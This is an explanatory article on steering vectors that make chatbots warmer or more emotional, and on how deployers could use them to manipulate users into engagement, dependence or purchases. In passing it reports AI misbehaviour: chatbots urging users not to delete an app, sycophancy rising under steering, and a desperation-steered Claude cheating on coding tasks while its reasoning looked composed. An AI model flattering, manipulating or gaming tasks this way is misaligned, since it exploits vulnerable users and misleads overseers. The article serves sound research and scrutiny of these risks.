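# Emotional steering of chatbots at inference time as a means of persuasion and manipulation by deployers

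## What is emotional steering, and who could use it on whom?

Emotional steering changes how warm, empathetic, sad or affectionate a chatbot sounds by altering the numbers its language model computes while producing a reply. The deployer, meaning the company or person that runs the model in a product, adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations. This doesn't require retraining the model or adding instructions to the conversation. Researchers developed the technique as a general tool for studying and controlling language models. It matters for persuasion because many people now talk to chatbots about their troubles, and the companies that run the chatbots may earn more when those people stay longer or come back.

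For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults and found that 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Eight per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Only 5 per cent reported using an AI designed for companionship, while 68 per cent reported using a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT. Emotional design could therefore reach people beyond the customers of companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant.

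### How a vector changes the tone

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write a reply, it uses all the text so far to compute how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It produces all its replies this way, including tender ones.

Within the loop, each token starts as a list of numbers, which the model passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token's running list of numbers as the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, does its calculation and adds the result back in. Some parts of a layer carry information across from earlier tokens, which is how a model can link "she" to a name two sentences back, and other parts work on one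 token alone. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's starting numbers and whatever the layers so far have added, and it does no processing itself. In large models the list runs to tens of thousands of numbers. The numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token are its activations.

Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and steering depends on this. The deployer's software adds the steering vector to the stream at a chosen layer, and the later layers process the altered sum as they would any other. Suppose a toy model has only three numbers per token, and at the chosen layer they are 0.2, −1.1 and 0.7. If the deployer applies the steering vector 0.4, 0, −0.2 at half strength, the numbers become 0.4, −1.1 and 0.6. The multiplier (a half, in this case) is the steering strength, usually written λ. At zero the model runs unchanged, and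 a negative value pushes the other way, so that a vector for warmth produces coldness.

In an early demonstration of emotional steering, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a model's activations on the word "Hate" from its activations on the word "Love". Without steering, the model completed "I hate you because" with an insult. When they added the difference to the model's activations, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

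Later work found finer distinctions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic extracted such a vector for each of 171 emotion words from the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The "loving" vector makes tokens such as "treasure" and "loved" more probable, and the "sad" vector does the same for "grief", "tears" and "lonely". They stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything, but whether it does hardly matters for persuasion, since the user responds to the words.

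### The other two ways to set a tone

Most deployers who want a warmer chatbot can ask for warmth in the system prompt and don't need vectors. The system prompt is text that the deployer places before the conversation and that users don't normally see. A companion app might use it to tell the chatbot that it is called Sam, speaks gently and remembers birthdays. Users can sometimes make a similar request themselves. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes a Warmth menu with the choices More, Default and Less. When asked for job interview tips, ChatGPT opens with "You've got this" on the warm setting, but goes straight to company research and practised answers on the cool one. These menus probably work through text too. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* describes them as a likely extension of custom instructions, the standing requests that a user can write for the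 model.

Training is slower and changes the model more deeply, because it alters the parameters, the stored numbers that determine what each layer calculates. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language companion to the work of Sofroniew and colleagues, explains how a model acquires an emotional manner. During pretraining the model learns to predict human writing, and patterns for emotions help it do this because an angry customer writes differently from a contented one. In post-training the developer shapes a character called the assistant. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, post-training strengthened the activation of "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" and weakened that of "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". Every user gets the resulting temperament until somebody retrains the model.

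Prompting changes a model's activations through the input text, training changes them through the parameters, and steering changes them directly. Since the first two methods already affect the activations, steering may not be worth the trouble. In the blog post *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, Sean Goedecke (2026) is fascinated by steering but not optimistic about it. He thinks prompting is enough for most basic purposes, and he expects training to work better for more ambitious ones.

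### Who can steer

Steering requires access to the activations, so it is open to whoever runs the model and closed to nearly everyone else.

The developers of closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the parameters on their own machines and can steer the models however they like. Anthropic has steered Claude in its research. As far as Goedecke knows, the large laboratories seldom steer their products, because they can train the behaviour in instead.

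A company that builds an app on another developer's closed model sends text through a programming interface and gets text back. Turner and colleagues point out that steering would also require the interface to expose the model's intermediate activations. The company behind a companion app built this way can write a system prompt telling the model to be tender, and it can buy whatever further training the developer sells, but it cannot add a steering vector.

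The restriction does not apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anybody can download. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues steered one of these, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, at its 31st layer for their experiments on people. A practical obstacle remained. Companies serve such models through software built for speed, and vLLM, one of the main open-source packages, gave no access to the model's internal states. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a free plug-in, maintained at IBM, that removes this limit but slows the model slightly. The operator names the vector, the layers and the strength in a configuration file, and can override all of these for a single request. Another plug-in, *vLLM Lens*, can also apply a vector to one request without affecting the others in the same batch. A deployer could therefore have one copy of a model sound affectionate to one customer and neutral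 to another at the same time.

Steering a model does not require a research laboratory. Ramp Labs, part of a company that sells expense-management software, built its own steering tool and demonstrated it, as a joke, with a model that turns every topic, including the weather, towards reimbursement. IBM's example of steering concerns how well a model follows instructions. These tools would work the same way with a vector for affection, although they were not made for emotional persuasion.

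A few customers have also been able to rent this capability. Goodfire's *Quickstart* documents Ember, a service that let customers adjust the internal features of Llama 3.3 70B without running the model themselves. In the simplest mode, the customer described the desired behaviour in ordinary words, and the service selected which features to adjust and by how much. Goodfire presented Ember as the first hosted service of its kind. According to API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, the company is now incorporating that work into a broader platform called Silico.

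### What a deployer might want from it

A deployer could have three aims in making a chatbot warmer, besides pleasing its users.

A deployer's most obvious motive is engagement, meaning more time and more visits. For example, someone might open an app for ten minutes before bed and still be typing forty minutes later because the chatbot is warm and curious about her day. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, cite a 2023 comparison in which users of Character.AI, a companion platform, spent on average four times as long with it as ChatGPT users spent with ChatGPT. The figure shows the commercial stakes but doesn't establish that warmth caused the difference, since people use the two products for different things.

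Dependence is continuing to want or rely on something out of proportion to the enjoyment or benefit it brings. A dependent user might feel real distress when the app is down for maintenance, or be unable to delete it even though the conversations have become dull. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues collect reports of heartbreak after a companion service changed its content policy, and of Replika chatbots that urged users not to delete the app. According to a summary by Harvard's D3 Institute, the researcher Julian De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four behavioural signs of attachment known from human relationships, including distress at separation. One of the studies behind this argument had only 14 participants, so it can show that such attachment occurs but provides little evidence of how common it is.

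The remaining aim is compliance, which means getting the user to do what the chatbot suggests. For example, after comforting a user for three weeks, a chatbot might mention that the premium plan would let the two of them talk without limits, and the user pays for it. Or it might give advice about a quarrel with a sister, and the user follows it. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues point to studies in which people more readily accepted advice from those they felt close to. Those studies looked at closeness between humans, so separate evidence is needed to show that the same is true of closeness to chatbots.

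They call the general pattern "social reward hacking", in which an AI system's social cues shape what users want in ways that serve a short-term measure, such as conversation length or good ratings, at the expense of users' long-term well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it. Developers train models on what users approve of, and users approve of flattery, so the models learn to flatter. Steering is more deliberate, because somebody has to choose the vector and set its strength.

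### Persuasion, manipulation and honest warmth

Persuasion here means changing what a person believes or does through communication, by fair means or unfair. Manipulation is persuasion that works by getting around a person's judgement or exploiting a weakness. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly distinguishes rational persuasion, which relies on reasons and evidence that the other person can examine, from manipulation, which undermines their ability to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead describes manipulation as influence that its target does not fully notice or understand. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) combines these ideas, treating the exploitation of vulnerabilities as the core of manipulation and concealment as a frequent feature.

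The exact definition of manipulation is disputed, as emotional cases illustrate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists emotional blackmail as a familiar tactic, with the example of a man who openly threatens to sulk and withdraw his friendship unless a woman does as he wishes. Most people would call this manipulation even though he hides nothing. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) offers a more practical test for chatbots, comparing the stated intent (to help, to inform) with any hidden one (to sell an upgrade, to retain the customer, to steer towards an outcome). Steering doesn't fit neatly into either account, because the user sees every affectionate word but not the setting that made affection likelier, or the reason for that setting.

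A warm manner isn't evidence of bad intent, though. A flat reply would be a poor response to a user who writes that everything is terrible. In that situation, Anthropic found the "loving" vector active in Claude before and during its sympathetic answer, without any steering. Despite their worries, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues accept that companions can give steady emotional support and ease loneliness. A mental-health service might steer its model towards patience for that reason. A user who picks "More" on ChatGPT's Warmth menu has openly chosen the tone.

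### What the evidence has to settle

Whether emotional steering deserves concern as a means of persuasion depends first on whether it can control a chatbot's behavior. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) reports that adding vectors to the residual stream can shift the empathy of a model's replies. By contrast, *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) finds at most partial shifts in automated empathy scores, even when a direction for empathy can be detected in the activations.

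Even if steering controls a chatbot reliably, it is harmless if it doesn't change users. So the evidence also has to show how steering affects users, over weeks as well as minutes. Wherever possible, it has to come from steered chatbots, because results from chatbots prompted or trained to be warm may not apply to steered ones.

Emotional steering can be hard to detect from outside the company. In one of Anthropic's experiments, steering Claude towards desperation made it cheat more often on programming tasks, and in some cases its written reasoning stayed composed throughout. Warmth is easier to notice because it shows in the wording, but a user, journalist or regulator cannot tell from a tender reply alone whether the warmth came from a steering vector, a system prompt or the model's training.

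## How is a steering vector for warmth or emotion made, and how well does it work?

Researchers make a steering vector for warmth from two sets of text, one warm and one cold. They usually average the model's activations over each set and subtract the cold average from the warm one, a method called difference of means. Another method, which takes more compute, adjusts the vector gradually until it has the desired effect on the model's replies. Both methods change the tone enough for people and automated graders to notice. How much else they change depends on how the two sets differed besides warmth and on how strongly the deployer applies the vector.

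### Subtracting one average from another

Suppose a developer has collected 100 affectionate replies to troubled users and 100 curt ones. The developer runs all 200 through the model without generating any text and records the activations at one chosen layer. Each token has its own list of numbers, so these must be reduced to one list per reply. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, which also used sets of 100, keeps only the list for the last token. Other methods average the lists for all the tokens.

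The software then averages the lists in each pile and takes the difference:

v = mean(warm) − mean(cold)

Suppose a toy model represents each token with three numbers, and the average is (2, 1, 0) for warm replies and (0, 1, 1) for cold ones. Subtracting the cold average from the warm one gives v = (2, 0, −1). The first number tends to be higher in warm replies, and the third tends to be lower. The second has the same average in both, so its entry in v is 0.

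When the model writes a reply, the software adds a multiple of v to the activations h of each new token at that layer:

h ← h + λv

If h is (1, 1, 1) and λ is 0.5, the result is (2, 1, 0.5).

Subtracting a curt reply about a tax form from an affectionate reply about a dead dog would put their differences in subject and vocabulary into the vector, along with the difference in affection. Averaging a hundred replies of each kind before subtracting mostly cancels the differences unrelated to warmth.

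### What else gets into the vector

Differences that correlate with warmth don't cancel out, so they remain in the vector. If the warm replies happen to be longer, or more of them concern bereavement, the steered model's replies may be rambling or mournful.

One precaution is to use the same situations for both the neutral and the emotional sets of responses. In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026) had each model answer every scenario twice, once neutrally and once in a given emotion. Another precaution is to correct the vector afterwards. Anthropic ran emotionally neutral text through Claude, found the main patterns of variation in its activations, and removed those patterns from every emotion vector.

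Cleaning can determine whether a vector works at all. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* on two small Qwen models, with half a billion and 3 billion parameters. They built vectors for eight emotions from Reddit comments and combined them into one that points from unpleasant emotions towards pleasant ones. They added this vector while the model judged whether a tweet or film review was positive, and measured how much it changed the odds of the model answering "positive" rather than "negative". For comparison, they did the same with 50 random vectors of equal length.

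The cleaned vector moved the odds further than all 50 random directions did, in both models, on both kinds of text and at every strength, whereas the uncleaned vector never moved them as far as the most effective random direction. On tweets, at the highest strength, the larger model's response was 1.21 for the cleaned vector, 0.59 for the best random direction and 0.28 for the uncleaned vector. The uncleaned vector probably did worse because a single pattern accounts for over 99 per cent of the variation in these models' activations on neutral text. If a vector contains much of that pattern, most of its length is unrelated to emotion.

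This test measured classification with single-word answers, on models far smaller than a companion app would normally run. Still, it shows why a demonstration of steering needs a random vector as a control. Adding any vector of a given size changes the output somewhat, so a developer who tries only the warmth vector can't tell how much of the change came from warmth.

### Learning the vector instead

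The difference of means measures how a model's activations differ between two sets of text. It doesn't test whether adding that difference will make the model write text like the first set. Kirk and colleagues used Bidirectional Preference Optimization, which trains directly for this effect, to make a vector for relationship-seeking. They use this term for chatbot behaviour meant to form a social bond, such as self-disclosure, simulated feeling and signs of personal investment in the user.

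Their training data consisted of paired replies to the same conversation, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B wrote 5,510 test cases from instructions that described both behaviours and set a scene, such as a user reaching out for emotional support. Another model, o1-mini, graded the cases for coherence, relevance and realism, and the team kept the 89 per cent that scored above 7 out of 10. For longer conversations, they made separate training examples with warm and cold earlier turns from the chatbot, so the vector had to work after either. This gave 15,896 examples for training and 245 for testing.

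The method is an adaptation of Direct Preference Optimization, a common way of training models on pairs of better and worse answers. It leaves the model's parameters alone and adjusts only the numbers in the vector v. For a reply r, define R(r) as the logarithm of how much more probable the reply becomes when the software adds the vector:

R(r) = log [ P(r with dv added) / P(r without it) ]

Here d is either +1 or −1, picked at random each time, so the software adds the vector in half the cases and subtracts it in the other half. Training looks for the v that makes the following quantity as small as possible on average over the examples:

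loss = −log σ( dβ ( R(warm reply) − R(cold reply) ) )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the steered model may depart from the original. Kirk and colleagues set β to 0.1.

If d is +1 and a candidate vector doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one, R is 0.69 for the warm reply and −0.69 for the cold reply. The difference is 1.39, which β scales down to 0.139, giving a loss of 0.63. A vector with no effect has a loss of 0.69, so training moves toward the candidate. When d is −1, the software subtracts the vector, and the loss falls only if that makes the cold reply more probable. Training therefore produces a single vector that works in both directions, which is what "bidirectional" refers to.

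Kirk and colleagues trained 32 candidate vectors at a range of layers in two sizes of Llama (8 and 70 billion parameters). They tried multipliers from −20 to +20 and found that the models were stable only between about −2 and +2. GPT-4o then graded replies steered within that range for relationship-seeking and coherence, producing 1.2 million scores. The team chose a vector at layer 31 of the 70-billion-parameter model because it best balanced a steep rise in relationship-seeking against a small loss of coherence. Middle layers generally worked best. Early layers process the surface of the text, and by the late layers the model has nearly determined its next token.

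To find the usable range of λ, the researchers ran the steered model on 12 standard benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Most scores stayed within 2 to 5 per cent of the unsteered model's when λ was between −1 and +1, and fell further at ±1.5. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with and flattering users at the expense of accuracy, was an exception and rose steadily with λ. Then 297 people read conversations with the model at different settings, held some of their own, and rated it on scales such as cold to warm, robot-like to human-like, and tool to friend. These ratings rose in a straight line with λ, while ratings for coherence showed no significant trend.

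That is the best evidence so far that adjusting one number can control how warm a chatbot seems to its users. But the relationship-seeking replies also included jokes, signs of a personality and claims to experiences that no language model has had, so results obtained with this vector can't be attributed to warmth alone.

### A map of 171 emotions

Anthropic made vectors for single emotions, using the difference of means on a much larger scale. For each of 171 emotion words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 in total, in which a character feels that emotion. Anthropic then ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. It subtracted the average across all the emotions from the average for each one, so the "sad" vector represents the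 difference between sad stories and emotional stories in general. It then cleaned the vectors using neutral text.

Anthropic tested whether such a vector responds to more than emotional words by using messages in which only a number changed. In one, a user says he feels great because he has just taken Tylenol and his pain has gone, and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 milligrams, which is safe, or 8,000, which can kill. The user is cheerful in both versions, but the "terrified" vector is clearly more active in the model's later layers when the dose is larger.

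The vectors also relate to each other as one would expect. Those for fear and anxiety point in similar directions, and those for joy and sadness point in roughly opposite ones. The direction along which the vectors vary most runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and accounts for 26 per cent of the variation. Across 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier psychological study, an emotion's position along this direction correlates at 0.81 with how pleasant they found it. The next direction accounts for 15 per cent of the variation and correlates at 0.66 with how intense or agitated the emotion is. Psychologists call these two dimensions valence and arousal and have long used them to map human emotions. Anthropic treats the match as a sanity check rather than a discovery, because a much simpler analysis of the emotion words might show the same thing.

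Outside deployers can't access Claude's activations, but they can access those of open-weight models, which have a similar map of emotions. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) studied Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier to distinguish the two using the model's activations, and they treated the emotions as far apart if the classifier could do this easily. The resulting map agreed significantly with human scores for valence and arousal at 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

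Their map of emotions is slightly bent. Strong emotions tend to be agitated whether or not they are pleasant, so the emotions lie along a V with neutral at its point. A steering vector can only push in a straight line, but Choi and Weber find that a straight line approximates the map well over short distances. This suggests that small pushes should stay close to real emotions and that large ones may move away from them.

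These results don't yet show that the vectors affect what the model does. Anthropic tested this by measuring Claude's preferences. It listed 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people of their savings, and asked Claude to choose between the two activities in each of the 4,032 possible ordered pairs. It used these choices to compute an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess, for each activity. Being trusted scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping with the fraud 583.

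Anthropic then added an emotion vector to the tokens naming half of the activities, at half the typical size of the model's activations, and left the other activities unsteered. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. In chess, a player evenly matched with an opponent would have a 77 per cent chance of winning after gaining 212 points, and about a 15 per cent chance after losing 303. Anthropic repeated this with 35 vectors, and those most closely associated with the model's ordinary likes and dislikes also tended to shift its choices most (a correlation of 0.85).

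So the emotion vectors affect which option the model picks as well as how it words its reply. Because Anthropic steered only the words that named an activity, the experiment is closer to making a task look attractive than to putting the model in a good mood. A deployer who steers every token of a reply is doing something different, and the effect may not be the same size.

### What readers notice

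Most research on steering relies on automated graders, but Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues used human raters in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2025). They made vectors for six basic emotions from Reddit comments hand-labelled in earlier research. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations on that emotion's comments and subtracted the average for the other categories. They then added the vector at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35.

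The 190 participants gave over 7,000 ratings. Each read the model's responses to one prompt, such as a request to comment on a customer's review, in all six emotions and at all eight strengths. They rated how much of each emotion the text conveyed, from 0 to 7, and how comprehensible it was. The average ratings for the intended emotion were as follows.

| Emotion | Unsteered (λ = 0) | Strongest steering (λ = 0.35) |
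|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

With steering, disgust and fear go from barely present to strong, while surprise doesn't change. Joy starts high, presumably because chat models sound cheerful without steering. It peaks at 4.63 at a steering strength of 0.30 and then falls.

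The effect sizes in the paper's abstract, 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear, measure how much the ratings depended on which emotion the researchers targeted. The effect sizes for steering strength, averaged over all six targets, are lower, at 0.291 for disgust and 0.113 for fear. The changes in the table show more plainly what steering did, though readers found the text harder to follow at the highest strengths.

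Human readers also noticed unintended emotions that an automated emotion classifier mostly missed. When the researchers steered towards anger, readers saw more disgust and sadness as well, and when they steered towards fear, readers also saw more sadness. The classifier mostly detected only the intended emotion in the same texts, although it labelled much of the anger as disgust. A developer who checks a "sad" or "caring" vector only with a classifier may therefore miss undertones that users notice.

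This study has two gaps as evidence about persuasion. Its six emotions didn't include warmth or affection, and its participants judged what a text conveyed rather than what it made them feel. They read isolated responses to someone else's prompt rather than talking to the model about their own lives.

Yong and colleagues covered more emotions, including trust and anticipation, but returned to automated grading. Their system, EmoVec, steered three open-weight models, and GPT-4o scored how strongly each reply expressed the intended emotion, from 0 to 100. At the highest of three strengths, average scores were 17 to 21 per cent higher than those of the unsteered models. In the smaller Qwen model, the average rose from 69.5 to 84.2. At the same strength, scores for trust, which a persuader would presumably value most, rose by 14 per cent in the smaller Qwen model and 19 per cent in Llama, but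 didn't rise in the larger Qwen model.

The content changed along with the tone. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical, the steered replies' similarity to the unsteered ones fell to 0.92 at the lowest strength and 0.80 at the highest. Some drop is unavoidable when the wording changes, but GPT-4o's rating of how well the replies kept their meaning also fell, to 77 out of 100.

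Two features of EmoVec are puzzling. As printed, the recipe first subtracts the average shift for each emotion, which is the quantity that the difference of means keeps, and then looks for the main direction in what remains. The system also adds its vectors at the last layer, because a simple classifier could detect emotion most easily there. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* found that layer unstable in two of its three models. In Mistral, steering towards emotional warmth there reduced the warmth score from 1.03 to almost zero, so a layer where emotion is easy to detect isn't always a good place to change it. EmoVec's scores are reasonable evidence that steering can raise several emotions in several models, but weaker evidence for its particular recipe.

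### Empathy has parts that compete

Deployers of mental-health and companion apps would probably care more about empathy than about joy or disgust. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, from September 2026, splits empathy into three parts. If someone writes that she has failed an exam and can't face her parents, the reply "I'm so sorry, that must hurt" is an emotional reaction. "You're afraid of having let them down" is an interpretation, because it shows an understanding of her situation. "What do you think they would say?" is an exploration, because it invites her to go on.

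The researchers made a vector for each part from peer-support posts and replies on Reddit. They steered three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and classifiers trained on human judgements scored the models' replies from 0 to 2 on each part. At layer 15, near the middle, each vector raised the score for its own part in all three models.

The vectors also changed scores other than the ones they targeted. On Llama, the exploration vector raised exploration by 0.57 and lowered emotional reaction by 0.225. The changes in the other two models were in the same direction but smaller. The interpretation vector also raised interpretation and lowered emotional reaction in two of the three models. A deployer who steers a chatbot to ask more questions, perhaps to keep people talking, may also make it less sympathetic.

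One cause of the trade-off is that a reply that opens with a question has less room for condolence. Another is the choice of examples. People who ask a poster questions on Reddit may be less inclined to express sympathy, and if so, the difference of means picks up both habits. The researchers tested this on Llama with piles of examples that matched exactly on the two parts they weren't targeting. The exploration vector then lowered emotional reaction by 0.05, compared with 0.12 for unmatched piles, and still raised exploration. So some of the trade-off comes from careless sampling, and a developer could reduce it by matching the examples, though this was a single run on one model.

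Emotional reaction, the component closest to ordinary warmth, was the hardest to raise. Adding its vector to these models at normal strength raised the score by only 0.08 to 0.12 points, while a one-line instruction to be warm raised it by 0.45 on Llama. Subtracting the vector had a larger effect, lowering the score by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

Scores from a second automated judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with the classifier's on emotional reactions and explorations, though they showed only about half as much change in Llama's explorations. They showed hardly any change in interpretation, with a slight fall for Qwen where the classifier's scores had risen. No human rated the steered replies. The researchers had also removed every post that mentioned suicide or self-harm, partly because such posts tend to trigger a model's standard safety replies. This makes sense for studying the mechanism, but it leaves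 the vectors untested on posts from the people for whom a mental-health app's tone matters most.

### Why too much strength damages the text

Any steering vector degrades the text if it is applied too strongly. Diallo and colleagues found that comprehensibility held steady up to a strength (λ) of about 0.15, then declined along with the variety of vocabulary and the share of content words. The decline was steepest for disgust and surprise, and the surprise vector also failed to produce surprise. The researchers excluded output at strengths above 0.35 from the experiment because it was often too poor.

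The toy model shows why this happens. Suppose two tokens have activations (1, 1, 1) and (−1, 2, 0). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.26. Adding the vector (2, 0, −1) to both at a strength of 10 gives (21, 1, −9) and (19, 2, −10), whose similarity is above 0.99. The original numbers are still in the sum, but the added vector is much larger. Llama and many other models also rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer processes it, which shrinks the original part further. The later layers then receive almost the same "warm" input for every token, with little information left about what the user said or how the sentence began. These layers were also trained on ordinary activations, never on ones like these.

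Errors then accumulate, because each odd word the model produces becomes part of its input for the next step, when the software applies the steering vector again. The text typically becomes repetitive.

Steering begins to damage a model before a reader would notice. One measure of this damage is perplexity, which is low when a model predicts ordinary text well. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Llama's perplexity rose from 8.0 without steering to 8.4 with the exploration vector at strength 1 and 10.1 at strength 2.

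Strength values can't be compared directly across studies. Kirk and colleagues went up to 1 at one layer, Diallo and colleagues up to 0.35 at every layer, and Yong and colleagues up to 50 at the last layer, and their vectors also had different lengths. Khan and colleagues avoid part of the problem by stating strength as a percentage of the size of the activation, from 1 to 5 percent. A deployer who downloads someone else's vector still has to find the usable range of strengths for each emotion in the model and layer they are using.

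The right strength may also vary from one message to the next. A user who asks for a clinic's opening hours needs a less emotional reply than one who says life has become meaningless. Yong and colleagues trained a small extra network to choose the strength from the context and tested it on 500 questions from a Chinese dataset of psychological counselling. An AI judge's score for emotional richness rose from 58 to 70 out of 100 for Llama and from 66 to 79 for the smaller Qwen model, while its scores for completeness and professionalism hardly changed. Each test covered only a single reply, and no clinician assessed the answers.

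## What does steering give a deployer that a prompt does not?

Steering lets a deployer set a chatbot's warmth with a number, change that number from one message to the next, and keep the warmth in place when a user asks for something else. It doesn't reliably produce more emotion than a good prompt, and in several published comparisons it produces less. Both are very cheap to run, so cost hardly affects the choice.

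### What a vector costs

The Llama model that Kirk and colleagues steered has 70 billion parameters and activations 8,192 numbers wide, so a steering vector for it is a list of 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, the vector takes up about 16 kilobytes, while the model's parameters take up 140 gigabytes.

Applying the vector takes one multiplication and one addition for each of those numbers, or about 16,000 operations per token. The model needs roughly two operations for each of its parameters, or 140 billion per token. Steering at one layer therefore increases the computation by about one part in 8.5 million. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) describes steering as adding no computation, which is very nearly right.

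A system prompt takes more computation than steering, though still not much. If the prompt is 500 tokens long, an 80-layer model has to attend to those tokens in every layer for each new token it generates, which takes about 1.3 billion operations, or 1 per cent of the total for that token. A company is unlikely to adopt steering to save 1 per cent, and the more elaborate steering methods can cancel the saving. *DIAL* (2026) describes a small add-on network that calculates a separate adjustment for every token. A 9-billion-parameter model with this add-on runs at 96 to 99 per cent of its normal speed.

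The one-off cost of making the vector varies much more. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) used 200 examples for each behaviour. If each example were 300 tokens long, the model would have to read 60,000 tokens, which would take minutes at most on a modern server. Kirk and colleagues trained their 32 candidate vectors on eight Nvidia H200 data-centre chips, after generating and grading thousands of examples. A small company could rent such chips by the hour, but it would probably spend more on staff time to write the examples and try out layers and strengths.

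### A number instead of an adverb

A deployer can write "be slightly affectionate" or "be intensely affectionate" in a system prompt, but can't know in advance how different the results will be. With a steering vector, the deployer can set the strength to 0.4 and raise it to 0.5 if the replies aren't affectionate enough.

Kirk and colleagues compared a steered Llama model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which they prompted with descriptions of matching levels of relationship-seeking. An automated grader scored the replies from 1 to 10. Raising the steering strength by one unit raised Llama's score by 2.39 points, while the equivalent change in the prompt raised Claude's by 1.83 points and GPT-4o's by 0.78. The steered replies were about 0.2 points less coherent than the prompted ones.

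This is weaker evidence for steering than it looks, because the comparison changes the model as well as the method. Llama might have responded just as steeply to a prompt. A steep slope also shows only that the setting has a large effect, while fine control requires the settings in between to behave predictably. The same team's finding that people's ratings of the steered model rose in a straight line is better evidence of fine control.

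*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) avoids the first problem by using both prompts and vectors on the same models. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, changing the prompt from medium to high intensity raised the share of replies that showed the intended emotion from 84.6 to only 87.3 per cent. Increasing a vector's strength from 3 to 5 raised the share from 50.3 to 74.5 per cent, but made the replies somewhat less fluent. These figures measure how many replies showed the emotion, not how strongly they showed it, but they fit the paper's general finding that vectors give smoother control over intensity.

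*DIAL* is more sceptical about ordinary vectors. Developers usually make them from examples that either have the trait or lack it, with nothing in between, so a higher strength doesn't reliably produce more of the trait. Its alternative starts from a method called classifier-free guidance, which makes a prompt itself adjustable. The software runs the model twice for each token, with and without the instruction, and combines the two probabilities:

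p ∝ p(without)^(1−α) × p(with)^α

Suppose the token "dear" has a probability of 1 per cent without an instruction to be affectionate and 4 per cent with it. Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary prompted result of 4 per cent. Setting it to 0.5 gives 2 per cent, and setting it to 2 gives 16 per cent, before the software rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Running the model twice takes more computation, so *DIAL* trains its add-on network to approximate the result in a single run. A deployer therefore needs control over how the model runs to get a graded scale, but does not need a conventional steering vector.

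### When the user asks for a different manner

Kirk and colleagues needed a chatbot whose manner participants couldn't change, since anyone who talked a cold chatbot into being warm would have left their experimental group. They tested this with simulated users who asked for a new manner halfway through a conversation, such as by telling the chatbot to talk like a close friend or act more like a tool. The steered model's relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 points on the ten-point scale, compared with 3.9 to 4.5 points for the prompted models. Llama without steering shifted about as easily as the prompted models, so the resistance came from the steering vector rather than from the model.

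The team ran this test at strengths of +1.5 and −1.5, beyond the range of −1 to +1 that it later used with people. A chatbot steered at 0.5 may be easier to persuade to change its manner. A deployer could also tell a prompted model to keep its manner whatever the user asks, which would probably narrow the gap between prompting and steering.

A second experiment found the same weakness in prompts, but steering worked less consistently than in the first. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used either a system prompt, steering or training to give three small open-weight models each of 11 personas, including a loving one and a sycophantic one. They then told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves, and a classifier tried to identify the persona from the reply. With system prompts, the models often went back to sounding like a standard assistant.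 Steering held up much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Training held up best on average.

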